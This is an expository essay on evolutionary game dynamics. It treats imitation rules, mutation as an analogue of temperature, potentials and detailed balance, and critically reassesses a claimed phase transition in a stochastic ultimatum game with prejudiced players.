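Without random switches, every finite population eventually ends up with a single strategy, while the deterministic equation predicts lasting coexistence. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) reconciles the two descriptions using quasi-stationary states, the distributions a population settles into before one strategy takes over. In Sandholm's example without random switches, a hundred players would typically stay near the mixture for at least tens of thousands of revisions each, and the deterministic equation describes the population well during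 that time.

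## What plays the part of temperature when strategies spread by imitation?

A player who follows the logit rule can choose any strategy, including one that nobody uses. In many models of evolution, strategies spread only by copying, because people imitate one another or organisms inherit their behaviour. Some of these models also have a temperature, which appears in the same formula as T in Glauber's rule, but raising it does not spread the population evenly over the strategies.

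### The Fermi rule and the Moran process

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, let one randomly chosen player compare her payoff π₁ with the payoff π₂ of another. She adopts the other player's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(π₂ − π₁))),

which physicists call the Fermi function. Here β is the strength of selection, and T = 1/β is the "temperature of selection". At β = 0 she copies half the time whatever the payoffs are, and at very large β she copies only players who earn more.

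Unlike a player under Glauber's rule, an imitator can switch only to a strategy she sees somebody else use, so a strategy that dies out never returns. Even without selection, a thousand players who start evenly split between two strategies all end up using the same one after an average of about 1,400 revisions each. Under the logit rule at a very high temperature, they would stay close to an even split.

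The temperature of selection controls how much payoffs influence which strategy wins. In one example, twenty players play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and half of them cooperate at first. Cooperation takes over half the time at β = 0. By the formula of Traulsen and colleagues, it takes over 11 per cent of the time at β = 0.01 and about once in 1.3 billion attempts at β = 0.1. (They add up payoffs instead of averaging them, so in the units used here these strengths are 0.2 and 2.)

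Biologists more often use the Moran process, in which one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) sets fitness to 1 − w + wπ, where w is the strength of selection. If selection is weak, the odds that a strategy gains rather than loses a user are almost the same as under the Fermi rule. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that, to first order in the strength of selection, a single mutant has the same chance of taking over under both processes, but the chances can differ at second order. If fitness is instead exp(βπ), the odds are exactly those of the Fermi rule.

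### Where the entropy goes

Suppose n of N players use strategy 1 and the rest use strategy 2. Write up(n) and down(n) for the probabilities that the next revision raises or lowers n by one. In the long run, the population must step from n to n + 1 as often as it steps back, because there is no other route between the two. The long-run probabilities therefore satisfy p(n + 1)/p(n) = up(n)/down(n + 1), and multiplying these ratios gives

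p(n)/p(0) = [up(0)/down(1)] × [up(1)/down(2)] × … × [up(n − 1)/down(n)].

Under the logit rule, up(n) contains the factor (N − n)/N, which is the probability that the revising player uses strategy 2. Similarly, down(n + 1) contains the factor (n + 1)/N. Dividing the first factor by the second gives (N − n)/(n + 1), and the product of these ratios is the number of ways to choose which n players use strategy 1. The logarithm of that number is the entropy.

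Under imitation, the revising player must also meet somebody who uses the other strategy. Both up(n) and down(n) then contain the same encounter factor, n(N − n)/N². From n = 1 onwards, nearly everything in the product of these factors cancels, leaving (N − 1)/(n(N − n)). The logarithm of this remainder grows at most like ln N, whereas the entropy of the whole population grows like N. With mutations just frequent enough to bring lost strategies back, the long-run distributions in a large population are therefore

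logit rule: ln p ≈ N(βv + S) + constant

Fermi rule: ln p ≈ Nβv + constant,

where v is the potential per player and S the entropy per player.

Sandholm obtains an exact version by adding, for each strategy, one player who always plays it. If the other players imitate using this kind of exponential rule and account for the effect of their own switch, each set of strategy shares has a probability proportional to exp(potential/T), regardless of how many arrangements of players produce those shares. This holds for any number of strategies if the game has a potential.

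For the three file formats, the potential is lowest at the even split and highest when everybody agrees, so the jump at T ≈ 0.361 disappears. With a thousand imitators at T = 10, agreement on a given format is about 300 trillion times as probable as an even split. All sets of shares become about equally probable only when T is comparable to the number of players, and the even split still has no advantage then.

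The potential appears in the exponent only because the Fermi rule makes the odds exponential in the payoff difference. In an example of Sandholm's, strategy 0 always pays 2 and strategy 1 pays 1 + 2x, where x is its share. Players copy others either at a rate proportional to the others' payoffs or at a rate proportional to how far their own payoff falls short of 4. Both rules lead to the replicator equation, which depends on the difference between the two switching rates. But the long-run distribution depends on the ratio of those rates, and in the very long run the first rule selects strategy 0, even though strategy 1 pays more once everybody uses it, while the second selects strategy 1. Under the Fermi rule, the two strategies tie to leading order.

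### Climbing the potential

When payoffs are symmetric, so that both members of a pair always get the same, the slope of v with respect to x_k is the payoff F_k. Under the replicator equation, v then changes at the rate

dv/dt = Σ_k F_k dx_k/dt = Σ_k x_k (F_k − F̄)².

This is the variance of payoffs in the population, so v never falls. The replicator equation increases v as steeply as possible if we measure the size of a small change in the shares by Σ_k (dx_k)²/x_k, which gives a change more weight when the strategy is rare. Among all changes of the same size, the one that raises v most has dx_k proportional to x_k(F_k − F̄). The average payoff here is 2v, so it rises too. In other matrix games with a potential, v still rises, but the average payoff can fall, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

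Large populations of imitators follow this equation, at a speed of β/2, when selection is weak. Now suppose that with a small probability ε a revising player picks one of the q strategies at random instead of imitating. The shares then follow

dx_k/dt = (β/2) x_k(F_k − F̄) + ε(1/q − x_k).

This is again a steepest ascent, but on the function

v(x) + (2εT/q) Σ_k ln x_k.

The added term is highest when all strategies are equally common and falls without limit as any strategy approaches extinction, so it acts much as entropy does under the logit rule. Its weight is 2εT, where ε is the mutation rate and T is the temperature of selection. Without mutation, the term vanishes at any temperature.

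In a large finite population, under the same approximation, the long-run probability of a set of shares is proportional to the exponential of βN times this function, apart from factors that matter less as N grows. The most probable state is therefore the one where the function is highest. With two file formats, the shares move continuously away from an even split as 2εT falls below 1/2. With three, the leading share jumps from a third to about 56 per cent when 2εT falls to about 0.370. At T = 10, the jump occurs when about 1.9 per cent of revisions are random. Under imitation, 2εT therefore plays the part of T, and the transition is still continuous with two strategies and discontinuous with three.

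### When one language takes over

Natalia Komarova, Partha Niyogi and Martin Nowak studied a threshold of this kind in 2001, in a model of how a population comes to share a grammar. People who communicate well have more children, and children learn their parents' grammar with occasional errors. The model uses the replicator-mutator equation, which Duong and Han (2019) analyse in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*. The equation reduces to the replicator equation when learning is perfect, and if children instead pick a grammar at random, an even split between grammars is an equilibrium whatever the payoffs.

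Suppose there are q grammars. Speakers of the same grammar get a payoff of 1 from talking to each other, and speakers of different grammars get a, which is less than 1. With probability ε, a child acquires a random grammar instead of the parent's. The shares then follow

dx_k/dt = (1 − ε) x_k(F_k − F̄) + εF̄(1/q − x_k).

The even split is always an equilibrium. If one grammar has a larger share x and the others are equally common, the equilibrium condition becomes

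ε/(1 − ε) = q(1 − a) x(1 − x) / ((q − 1)F̄).

The right side gives the level of error that a leading share of x can withstand. With two grammars, it is highest at x = 1/2 and falls as the lead grows, so a lead appears gradually once ε drops below (1 − a)/2. With three or more, the right side is still rising at x = 1/q, so a moderate lead can withstand more errors than a tiny one, and the lead appears abruptly at the threshold.

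With ten grammars and a = 1/2, the even split remains stable as learning improves until ε falls to 1/12, where the leading grammar's share jumps from 10 to 83 per cent. If learning then gets worse, that grammar remains dominant until ε rises to about 0.18, where its share, by then 43 per cent, drops back to 10. A child learns the parent's grammar with a probability of 92.5 per cent at the first threshold and 83.6 per cent at the second. Both thresholds are spinodals, and between them the population's history determines which of the two states it is in.

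Two strategies can also produce a jump if one is better than the other. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2005) studies a game in which two players get 2 each if both use the first strategy, 1 each if both use the second, and nothing if they differ. Players also switch spontaneously, at the same rate in both directions. Above a rate of about 0.11, the state in which most players use the worse strategy no longer exists. In a population that was in that state, the better strategy's share jumps from about 20 to 94 per cent in the paper's equation. If spontaneous switching becomes rarer again, most players keep using the better strategy.

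### When mutations are rare

If each mutant's strategy either dies out or takes over before the next mutation occurs, the population is nearly always uniform. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations* that, in the limit of rare mutations, one need only follow the moves from one uniform population to another. The probability of a move from everyone playing i to everyone playing j is the probability that a j mutant appears times the probability ρ_ij that it takes over.

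How rare mutations must be depends on the game. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) gives a rate below 1/(N ln N) as sufficient for most games, or about 0.002 for a hundred players. If each of two strategies does better when rare, they coexist for so long that the rate must be below exp(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for a hundred players.

For two strategies i and j, let n be the number of j players. Traulsen and Hauert show that ρ_ij/ρ_ji is the product of up(n)/down(n) from n = 1 to N − 1. Both probabilities in each ratio refer to the same n, so the encounter factors cancel exactly. The Fermi rule leaves exp(β[π_j(n) − π_i(n)]), where, averaging over the N − 1 other players as they do,

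π_j(n) = [(n − 1)A_jj + (N − n)A_ji]/(N − 1),

π_i(n) = [nA_ij + (N − n − 1)A_ii]/(N − 1).

Summed over n, the coefficients n and N − n each give N(N − 1)/2, while n − 1 and N − n − 1 each give (N − 1)(N − 2)/2. The result is

ln(ρ_ij/ρ_ji) = β[(N/2)(A_ji − A_ij) + ((N − 2)/2)(A_jj − A_ii)].

Dividing payoffs by N instead of N − 1 multiplies this by (N − 1)/N, which hardly matters in a large population.

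In a large coordination game, the ratio favours the risk-dominant strategy at any strength of selection, but it does not show how likely a takeover is. Under weak selection, a single mutant has a better chance than the 1/N of pure luck only if its strategy begins to earn the higher payoff before it reaches a third of the population. Risk dominance only requires this to happen before the strategy reaches a half, so both strategies can have a worse chance than luck. Under stronger selection, takeovers can be extremely rare. With a hundred players, two equally good file formats and β = 1, a single mutant succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

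### Detailed balance among uniform populations

If all mutations are equally likely, the moves between uniform populations satisfy detailed balance exactly when the log ratios sum to zero around every loop. On the loop from i to j to k and back to i, the terms with A_ii, A_jj and A_kk cancel. What remains is βN/2 times

(A_ji − A_ij) + (A_kj − A_jk) + (A_ik − A_ki).

This is zero exactly when A_ij + A_jk + A_ki = A_ik + A_kj + A_ji, which is the triple condition for a potential. It is enough to check loops of three states, because a population can move directly between any two uniform states, so any longer loop splits into triangles.

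The repeated prisoner's dilemma violates the condition. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) consider players who always defect, always cooperate, or use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move. They found that populations cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. The loop sum explains this direction because it is positive along the cycle. It equals 4.5 for ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, averaged over the rounds. Under the Fermi rule with twenty players and β = 0.1, the cycle is therefore exp(4.5) ≈ 90 times as probable as its reverse.

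### Population size as inverse temperature

When the triple condition holds, the log ratio is close to βN times the difference in potential per player between the two uniform populations. Writing v_i for the potential per player when everybody uses i, the long-run probabilities are approximately

p_i ∝ exp(βN v_i).

The distribution over uniform populations is a Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature βN, so doubling the population has the same effect as halving the temperature of selection.

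Suppose matching on format A gives a slightly higher payoff than matching on format B, and β = 1. With a hundred players, an advantage of 4.5 per cent makes a population of only A users nine times as probable as one of only B users. With ten thousand players, an advantage of 0.044 per cent has the same effect. The response to a payoff change therefore becomes a jump as the population grows. But changing β or N cannot cause a transition between disorder and agreement here, because the population is uniform whatever their values.

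Population geneticists reached a similar formula first. In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) draw a precise analogy between some models of evolution and thermodynamics. When mutations are rare, the long-run probability of a genotype is proportional to its fitness raised to a power close to the population size, N. The logarithm of fitness corresponds to negative energy, and population size corresponds to inverse temperature. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives the power for the Moran process as N − 1 if birth comes before death in each step and N − 2 if death comes first. With birth first, a genotype whose fitness is 1 per cent higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable in a population of 101, and about 21,000 times as probable in a population of 1,001.

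In Sella and Hirsh's formula, each genotype has a fixed fitness, but in a game, fitness depends on what the other players do. The potential therefore has to replace fitness in the formula.

Mutation rates that differ between strategies bring back something like entropy. Sella and Hirsh treat this bias as a chemical potential, while *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* calls it "mutational entropy". The bias adds a term to the log probabilities that does not grow with the population size N, so it matters most in small populations. In Fudenberg and Imhof's three-strategy example with the Moran process, strategy 2 has 6 per cent of the long-run probability in a population of ten, but 87 per cent if its users mutate a hundred times less often. In a population of fifty, the same change raises its probability from almost nothing to only 0.4 per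 cent.

The same example shows a limit of the analogy. With equal mutation rates, strategy 1 has 72 per cent of the probability and strategy 3 has 22 per cent in a population of ten, but in a population of fifty they have 8 and 92 per cent. Changing the temperature alone cannot reverse which of two states with fixed energies is more probable. Changing the population size can do so here because payoffs also depend slightly on N, since players do not interact with themselves.

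*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* accepts the logarithm of fitness as negative energy but objects to equating population size with inverse temperature. In a given environment, probabilities depend only on the product of population size and inverse temperature, so the article keeps the two separate. The formula for the Fermi rule supports this objection, since it contains βN and selection can be weak in a large population. In *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Barton and Coe (2009) nevertheless find the analogy useful beyond single genotypes, because it justifies approximating the evolution of quantitative traits by maximum entropy.

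When selection is very weak, with βN far below 1, every strategy has an average share close to 1/q at any mutation rate. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, point out that the shares can still fluctuate widely. With three strategies, for example, each can average one third even if nearly everyone plays the same strategy at almost any given time. They also calculate which strategies have average shares slightly above 1/q. In a game with a potential, rare mutations favour strategies whose uniform populations have a high potential, while frequent mutations favour strategies that earn more against an even mixture. Suppose strategy 1 earns 3 against itself and nothing otherwise, while strategies 2 and 3 earn 2 against themselves and each other and nothing against strategy 1. By their formula, strategy 1's average share is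 above one third if fewer than three mutations occur per N births, and it falls gradually through one third as mutations become more frequent.

### Is social temperature more than a metaphor?

In 2008, physicists disagreed about what could turn "social temperature" from a figure of speech into a measurable quantity. Floría, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2008), in *Social Network Reciprocity as a Phase Transition in Evolutionary Cooperation*, proposed a definition based on entropy alone. In their model, a large group of people imitate their contacts in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone in the group is linked to one person who always defects and to another who always cooperates. If the members have no links to each other and a share c of them cooperate, the entropy per person changes with c at the rate

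β = ln[(1 − c)/c].

Floría and colleagues call this an inverse temperature, β. When a lone defector gets b, mutual cooperation pays 1 and all other payoffs are zero, c approaches 1/(b + 1) in a sufficiently large group, so β is ln b. In simulations where each member also had four contacts within the group, fluctuations in cooperation peaked at a critical value of b. They took this as evidence of a genuine phase transition and concluded that social temperature is a legitimate social indicator.

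*A note on temperature without energy* (Kułakowski, 2008) agrees that a quantitative definition is possible but disputes this one. In physics, the derivative of entropy with respect to energy is 1/T, but with respect to volume it is pressure divided by T, and with respect to the number of particles it involves the chemical potential. It has not been established which of these quantities cooperation resembles, so it is unclear how T enters the derivative of entropy with respect to cooperation.

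Kułakowski instead uses the rate of random switching as the counterpart of temperature. In his model, each person has three neighbours and imitates them, sometimes switches at random, and responds to mass media that promote one option. Let y be twice the rate of random switching divided by the rate of imitation. When y is above 1, a weak media campaign shifts opinion by an amount proportional to 1/(y − 1). A magnet above its critical temperature T_c likewise responds to a weak field in proportion to 1/(T − T_c), so he identifies y with temperature. Below y = 1, a majority forms without any campaign and grows continuously as y falls.

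Kułakowski's definition is more useful for predicting a transition because it uses the rate of random switching, a cause that one could measure or change separately from the outcome. In the simplest case of the model of Floría and colleagues, β is another way of writing the share of cooperators, so one must know the outcome to calculate it. Kułakowski's definition also matches the result for the Fermi rule, where mutation relative to selection determines whether the population is disordered.

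Temperature is so useful in physics because two bodies in contact reach the same temperature. Neither definition has this property. Kułakowski left open whether social scientists would find his version useful, but thought they might if physicists could show that randomness spreads from one event to another in a similar way. In the models of imitation considered here, the temperature of selection and the mutation rate are fixed, so contact between two groups would not bring their values closer together.

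## Is the sudden rise of spite in the ultimatum game a phase transition?

Among prejudiced players in the ultimatum game, the share who are spiteful jumps from almost nothing to about one half. Patra and colleagues call this a first-order phase transition, but the step in the payoffs is enough to explain the jump.

### Eight ways to bargain

Two players divide a sum of 1, and each acts as both proposer and responder. Offers and demands are either high (h) or low (l), with l < h ≤ 0.5, and a responder accepts any offer that meets her demand.

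A strategy in the ultimatum game consists of an offer and a demand. A high offer with a high demand is fair, a high offer with a low demand is altruistic, a low offer with a low demand is unfair, and a low offer with a high demand is spiteful. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *Stochastic ultimatum game* that the last strategy is called spiteful because it makes agreement unlikely, which leaves both players worse off.

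Each of the four strategies has an unprejudiced version, which treats everybody alike, and a prejudiced version, making eight in total. Prejudiced players recognise one another by the prejudice itself, so the model does not need a separate group marker. When they play each other, they raise low offers and lower high demands by e, the intensity of prejudice, which lies between 0 and h − l. When they play unprejudiced players, they lower high offers to h − e and raise low demands to l + e.

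The sudden rise of spite depends on one kind of deal, in which a prejudiced player makes a low offer to another prejudiced player with a high demand. The responder accepts once e reaches e_c = (h − l)/2, which is 0.2 for the values used in most of the simulations, l = 0.1 and h = 0.5.

### What the simulations found

Patra and colleagues simulated the Moran process with populations of 10, 20 and 100, selection strengths w of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, and a probability of 0.05 that an offspring takes one of the other seven strategies.

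Under the weakest selection, about a quarter of the players were spiteful and half were prejudiced, as expected if all eight strategies were equally common. With a hundred players and w = 0.95, nearly everybody was prejudiced. At these settings, spiteful players were rare at e = 0.15 but made up about half the population at e = 0.25, with unfair players making up most of the rest. The rise came at e = 0.2 for every population size and was larger in larger populations. Mutation rates from 0.005 to 0.1 gave the same pattern, with a smaller rise when mutations were more frequent.

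Past the threshold, spite declined slightly as e approached 0.4. At that value, prejudiced players all offer 0.5 to one another and accept any offer of at least 0.1, so their four strategies earn the same payoff.

Patra and colleagues also asked which strategies are evolutionarily stable. A strategy is stable if a rare newcomer does worse than the residents. It is weakly stable if some newcomers can do equally well but none can do better.

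| Strategy | e below 0.2 | e from 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| prejudiced fair | weakly stable | not stable |
| prejudiced altruistic | not stable | not stable |
| prejudiced spiteful | not stable | weakly stable |
| prejudiced unfair | stable | weakly stable |
| unprejudiced fair | weakly stable | weakly stable |
| unprejudiced altruistic | not stable | not stable |
| unprejudiced spiteful | not stable | not stable |
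| unprejudiced unfair | stable | stable |

To study the long run, Patra and colleagues used the process with rare mutations and started with everybody unprejudiced and fair. At a selection strength of β = 0.95, spite stayed near zero for e = 0.15. For e = 0.25 it rose towards one half and ended up higher with a hundred players than with ten or twenty. At β = 95 the order reversed, and the population of a hundred had the least spite. They attribute this to the weak stability of spite, which they think makes spiteful residents easier to invade in large populations.

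### The argument from physics

The paper first argues for a phase transition from the curve of spite's frequency against e. It treats the frequency as the order parameter and e as the control parameter, and the jump becomes sharper as N grows, as it would in a system approaching infinite size. Patra and colleagues describe the population as an "all-to-all coupled eight-state Potts model" at constant temperature. They mention that the payoffs change discontinuously at the threshold and treat this as a change in the system's energy.

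The sudden rise of spite does not involve an absorbing state, which is a configuration that a system can never leave. Many nonequilibrium transitions do involve one, such as the extinction of a strategy. Here mutations keep every configuration within reach, so the long-run distribution is unique on each side of the threshold.

That last observation is correct, but it counts against the analogy. Such a population responds smoothly to smooth changes in its switching probabilities, so a jump with ten players must come from a jump in those probabilities.

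### The step is in the payoffs

The calculations from here on apply the published rules, but Patra and colleagues do not report these results. The first calculation gives the payoffs among three of the prejudiced strategies, with l = 0.1 and h = 0.5. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff just below e = 0.2 and the second is the payoff at e = 0.2.

| | against fair | against spiteful | against unfair |
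|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.8 |
| spiteful | 0.5, 1.2 | 0, 1 | 0.7, 1 |
| unfair | 0.5, 1.2 | 0.3, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two spiteful players refuse each other's offers below the threshold and accept them above it, so their payoff goes from 0 to 1. In all, seven of the 64 entries in the full payoff matrix jump.

Above the threshold, the payoff rows for spiteful and unfair players are identical. Their payoffs against the four unprejudiced strategies are also identical, for any value of e. Both make the same offers, and although their demands differ, neither receives an offer that falls between the two demands. Prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced unfair players therefore make the same deals with everybody. Spite reaches one half because these two strategies have equal payoffs and so share the population equally on average.

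Below the threshold, a spiteful player rejects low offers from other prejudiced players and loses l + e each time, but above it she accepts them all. Spite therefore becomes common at the point where it no longer lowers anyone's payoff in games between prejudiced players.

It also casts doubt on the study's results for infinite populations. Patra and colleagues solved the replicator equation from a grid of starting points and counted only the runs that ended with a single strategy, which were 75 per cent of runs below the threshold and 42 per cent above it. But two strategies with equal payoffs grow at equal rates, so the ratio between them never changes. Above the threshold, a population that contains both can't end up with a single strategy unless both die out and a third takes over. The count therefore leaves out the typical outcome, a mixture whose proportions depend on the starting point.

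The jump in spite grows with population size. Suppose prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced unfair players are the only two types, mutations are rare and β = 0.95. The log-odds of spite against unfairness are then β[1 − N(l + e)] below the threshold and zero above it. At the threshold, e = 0.2, the long-run share of spite jumps from 13 to 50 per cent with ten players, from 0.9 to 50 per cent with twenty, and from practically zero to 50 per cent with a hundred.

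So the jump is vertical at every population size N, and only its height depends on N. In the magnets Kadanoff describes, by contrast, the change is gradual in a small system and gets steeper as the system grows.

The position of the jump supports the same conclusion. The threshold for spite is 0.2 at every population size, selection strength and mutation rate, because it comes from a single inequality between an offer and a demand, not from a balance between potential and entropy. Patra and colleagues see a sign of universality in the fact that only h − l matters. In physics, universality means that different systems show the same qualitative behaviour, and sometimes the same numbers, whereas here the word describes the solution of l + e = h − e, which is e = (h − l)/2.

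Their own variant of the model supports this reading. When they made players hostile to the unprejudiced but removed the favouritism towards their own kind, they found no sharp rise in spite. Without the favouritism, a low offer of l always meets a high demand of h within the group. No deal changes from refused to accepted between e = 0 and e = h − l, so the payoffs have no step.

### The missing energy

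The comparison with a Potts model requires an exact potential. The triple condition can rule one out by comparing the payoffs around a cycle of three strategies in one direction with those in the other. The unprejudiced fair (F), spiteful (S) and unfair (U) players are enough to settle whether the game has one.

When F meets S, only F's offer succeeds, so F keeps 1 − h and S gets h. When S meets U, only S's offer succeeds, which leaves S with 1 − l and U with l. When U meets F, only F's offer succeeds, so U gets h and F keeps 1 − h. The two sums are

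A_FS + A_SU + A_UF = (1 − h) + (1 − l) + h = 2 − l,

A_FU + A_US + A_SF = (1 − h) + l + h = 1 + l.

They differ by 1 − 2l, which is zero only if l = 1/2. Since l < h ≤ 1/2, the game never has an exact potential. These payoffs don't depend on prejudice, so this holds on both sides of the threshold.

The violation is large. When mutations are rare, the log of the odds between a takeover of i by j and its reverse is β[(N/2)(A_ji − A_ij) + ((N − 2)/2)(A_jj − A_ii)]. For N = 100, β = 0.95, l = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the three steps of the loop give

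- fair to unfair: 0.95 × [50 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 49 × (1 − 1)] = 0
- unfair to spiteful: 0.95 × [50 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 49 × (0 − 1)] = −8.55
- spiteful to fair: 0.95 × [50 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 49 × (1 − 0)] = 46.55

The sum is 38, so a round trip in this direction is e^38, or about 3 × 10^16, times as probable as the same trip in reverse. Under detailed balance, the two would be equally probable. Populations seldom complete this loop in either direction, because spiteful mutants rarely displace unfair residents, but a Gibbs distribution requires this equality even for rare loops.

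Patra and colleagues suggest the population's collective payoff as the counterpart of negative energy, while noting that the analogy is closer in potential games. Collective payoff can't serve as negative energy here because every accepted offer divides a sum of 1, so the total payoff is just the number of accepted offers. A population of fair players and a population of unfair players both accept every offer, so they would have the same energy. Yet below the threshold, the long-run simulations end with unfair players almost exclusively.

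The study cites the review by Szabó and Borsos for the analogy, but that review deals with potential games, and the ultimatum game is not a potential game. The phrase "eight-state Potts model" is accurate only in that each player has eight options and interacts with every other player.

### Why a larger population can have less spite

Patra and colleagues' explanation of the reversal at β = 95 doesn't fit their payoffs. Above the threshold, only a prejudiced unfair mutant does as well as the prejudiced spiteful residents. A single such mutant takes over with probability 1/N, which falls as the population size N grows.

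A more likely cause is that large populations get stuck before they reach their long-run distribution. The only strategy in the table that is fully stable on both sides of the threshold is that of the unprejudiced unfair player. In a population of these players, residents earn 1 from each other, while a prejudiced newcomer who makes low offers earns 0.9 from each resident. But prejudiced newcomers also refuse the residents' low offers, so they earn more than the residents only once they exceed a tenth of the population.

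In a population of ten, the first mutant already makes up a tenth of the players, and at β = 95 it takes over with a probability of about one half. That probability falls to about 1 in 300 with twenty players and about 6 × 10^−20 with a hundred. With one mutation of each kind per thousand steps, a population of a hundred would need about 10^22 steps to escape, whereas Patra and colleagues report their main long-run distribution after a million steps.

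One can also estimate how many populations get stuck. From the unprejudiced fair start, a hundred players at e = 0.25 drift to unprejudiced altruism, which earns the same payoff. Five kinds of mutant then almost always take over when they appear: the unprejudiced unfair player and all four prejudiced types. About one population in five therefore gets trapped. The rest end up divided between prejudiced spite and prejudiced unfairness, so spite would settle at about 40 per cent instead of 50. At β = 0.95 a mutant escapes the trap with probability about 3 per cent, and the reversal disappears, as it does in the simulations. On this account, the true long-run share of spite at β = 95 is about one half even with a hundred players.

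### What survives of the comparison

The frequency of spite changes discontinuously, which is enough to count as a phase transition in some parts of the literature. Helbing and Johansson (2009), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions*, use replicator equations without noise to study two groups that prefer different behaviours. They call a transition first-order when stable states appear or disappear in remote places as a parameter crosses a threshold. The rise of spite meets this definition because prejudiced spite becomes weakly stable at e_c and prejudiced fairness loses its stability. But the definition concerns the solutions of a differential equation, and requires neither an energy nor a jump that emerges only in the limit of many players.

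Defining a transition through the infinite limit doesn't settle whether this is a phase transition either. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses a proposal by Mainwood and Butterfield that a finite system has a phase transition if its infinite counterpart has a singularity. By that definition, ten players in the ultimatum game would have a phase transition, but so would people who never interact and whose reward for one option suddenly rises. The definition is useful for systems whose finite versions are smooth, and the finite ultimatum game is not smooth.

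Patra and colleagues also compare the threshold to a tipping point, a shift that is often irreversible, and warn that spite could appear without any perceptible sign. The model does imply that there would be no warning, because nothing builds up before the offer meets the demand, but it doesn't imply that the shift is irreversible. If e falls back below 0.2, unfair players immediately earn 0.3 more than spiteful ones from every prejudiced player who makes low offers. At w = 0.95, most of the prejudiced spite would be gone within about ten generations.

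Bargaining can still produce collective transitions. In *Defense mechanisms of empathetic players in the spatial ultimatum game*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2012) found both continuous and discontinuous transitions on a lattice where players have a few discrete strategies and each offers as much as they demand. Pattern formation drives the behaviour in this model.

### A test that would decide

The way to separate a collective jump from a built-in one is to remove the step. Real people do not all refuse 0.299 and accept 0.300, so suppose that a prejudiced responder with a high demand accepts a prejudiced player's low offer with probability

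a = 1/(1 + exp(−2(e − e_c)/σ)).

Here 2(e − e_c) is the amount by which the offer exceeds the demand, and σ is the width of the zone of doubt. All payoffs now vary smoothly with e. If the rise of spite is collective, it should become steeper without limit as N grows.

Above the threshold, unfair and spiteful players share the population. Against any prejudiced player who makes low offers, an unfair player earns (1 − a)(l + e) more than a spiteful one. This advantage is the same whether the opponent is spiteful or unfair, so spite doesn't become more attractive as it spreads. K is therefore zero in the two-strategy condition for a jump, and the feedback that makes file formats jump is absent.

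With rare mutations, the share of spite in this contest is

1/(1 + exp(β(1 − a)[N(l + e) − 1])).

With σ = 0.02 and β = 0.95, spite reaches 25 per cent at e ≈ 0.233 for a hundred players, 0.257 for a thousand and 0.281 for ten thousand. It rises from 5 to 45 per cent over an interval of 0.029 in e for a hundred players and 0.028 for ten thousand. A larger population therefore shifts the curve to the right but barely changes its steepness. If the mutation rate instead stays fixed as N grows, selection against spite and mutation towards it balance at a single share of spite, which varies smoothly with e.

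The other six strategies could still cause a jump. Fair and unfair players have a coordination problem, since each type deals best with its own kind. A uniform population of prejudiced fair players becomes open to invasion at e ≈ 0.21, when high demanders accept about 72 per cent of low offers. If the population started with only these players, they might disappear abruptly. Only a simulation of all eight strategies, with several population sizes and starting points, would show whether that happens.

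*Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation* (DeVille and Galiardi, 2015) shows what a phase transition would look like. Two strategies compete in a Moran process with fixed payoffs. Strategy A earns 4 against itself and 2 against B, while B earns 4 against itself and 1 against A. At low mutation rates, either strategy can keep a majority. In the paper's equation for an infinite population, the B majority disappears when the mutation probability passes about 7.8 per cent, and A's share jumps from about 27 to 88 per cent. Neither the payoffs nor the mutation probability changes abruptly, so the jump comes from the population dynamics.

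A small jump in such a curve is easy to miss by eye. In a second example from the same paper, with payoffs of 4 and 1 for A and 3 and 2 for B, the two majorities seem to merge smoothly in a simulation of 2,000 players, but the equation gives a jump from 41 to 50 per cent at a mutation probability of about 8.6 per cent.

Physicists therefore look at the whole distribution as well as the average. *Observation of FSS for a First Order Phase Transition* describes Lee and Kosterlitz's indicator of a first-order transition, in which the energy distribution has two peaks and the dip between them deepens as the system grows. Small systems can show two peaks when the transition is not first-order, or lack them when it is. In *First-order directional ordering transition in the three-dimensional compass model* (2014), the two peaks appeared only on lattices with more than 32 sites along each side.

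The ultimatum game has no energy, so one would have to use strategy frequencies instead. The share of spiteful players alone would be a poor choice when mutations are rare. Above the threshold, the population is then usually all spiteful or all unfair, so the distribution of this share has two clear peaks even though the two strategies are equivalent. Counting spiteful and unfair players together, and keeping the mutation rate fixed as N grows, would avoid this false positive.

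## Does the jump survive when players meet only their neighbours?

Three file formats produce a jump when everyone responds to the same overall shares, but not on a square lattice, where each player interacts only with her four nearest neighbours. Szabó and Borsos report that the Potts model, and with it the pure coordination game, has a continuous transition on this lattice with up to four strategies and a discontinuous one with five or more. On a three-dimensional lattice, three strategies are enough for a jump.

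Blume's theorem also applies when players meet only their neighbours, because a lattice game of this kind still has a potential, the sum over neighbouring pairs. But this potential depends on how the strategies are arranged on the lattice as well as on their shares, so counting the configurations with given shares is no longer enough.

In what follows, a player's payoff is the average over her four neighbours. The lattice studies add up the four payoffs instead, so their published noise levels are four times the ones given here.

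### Agreement without a leader

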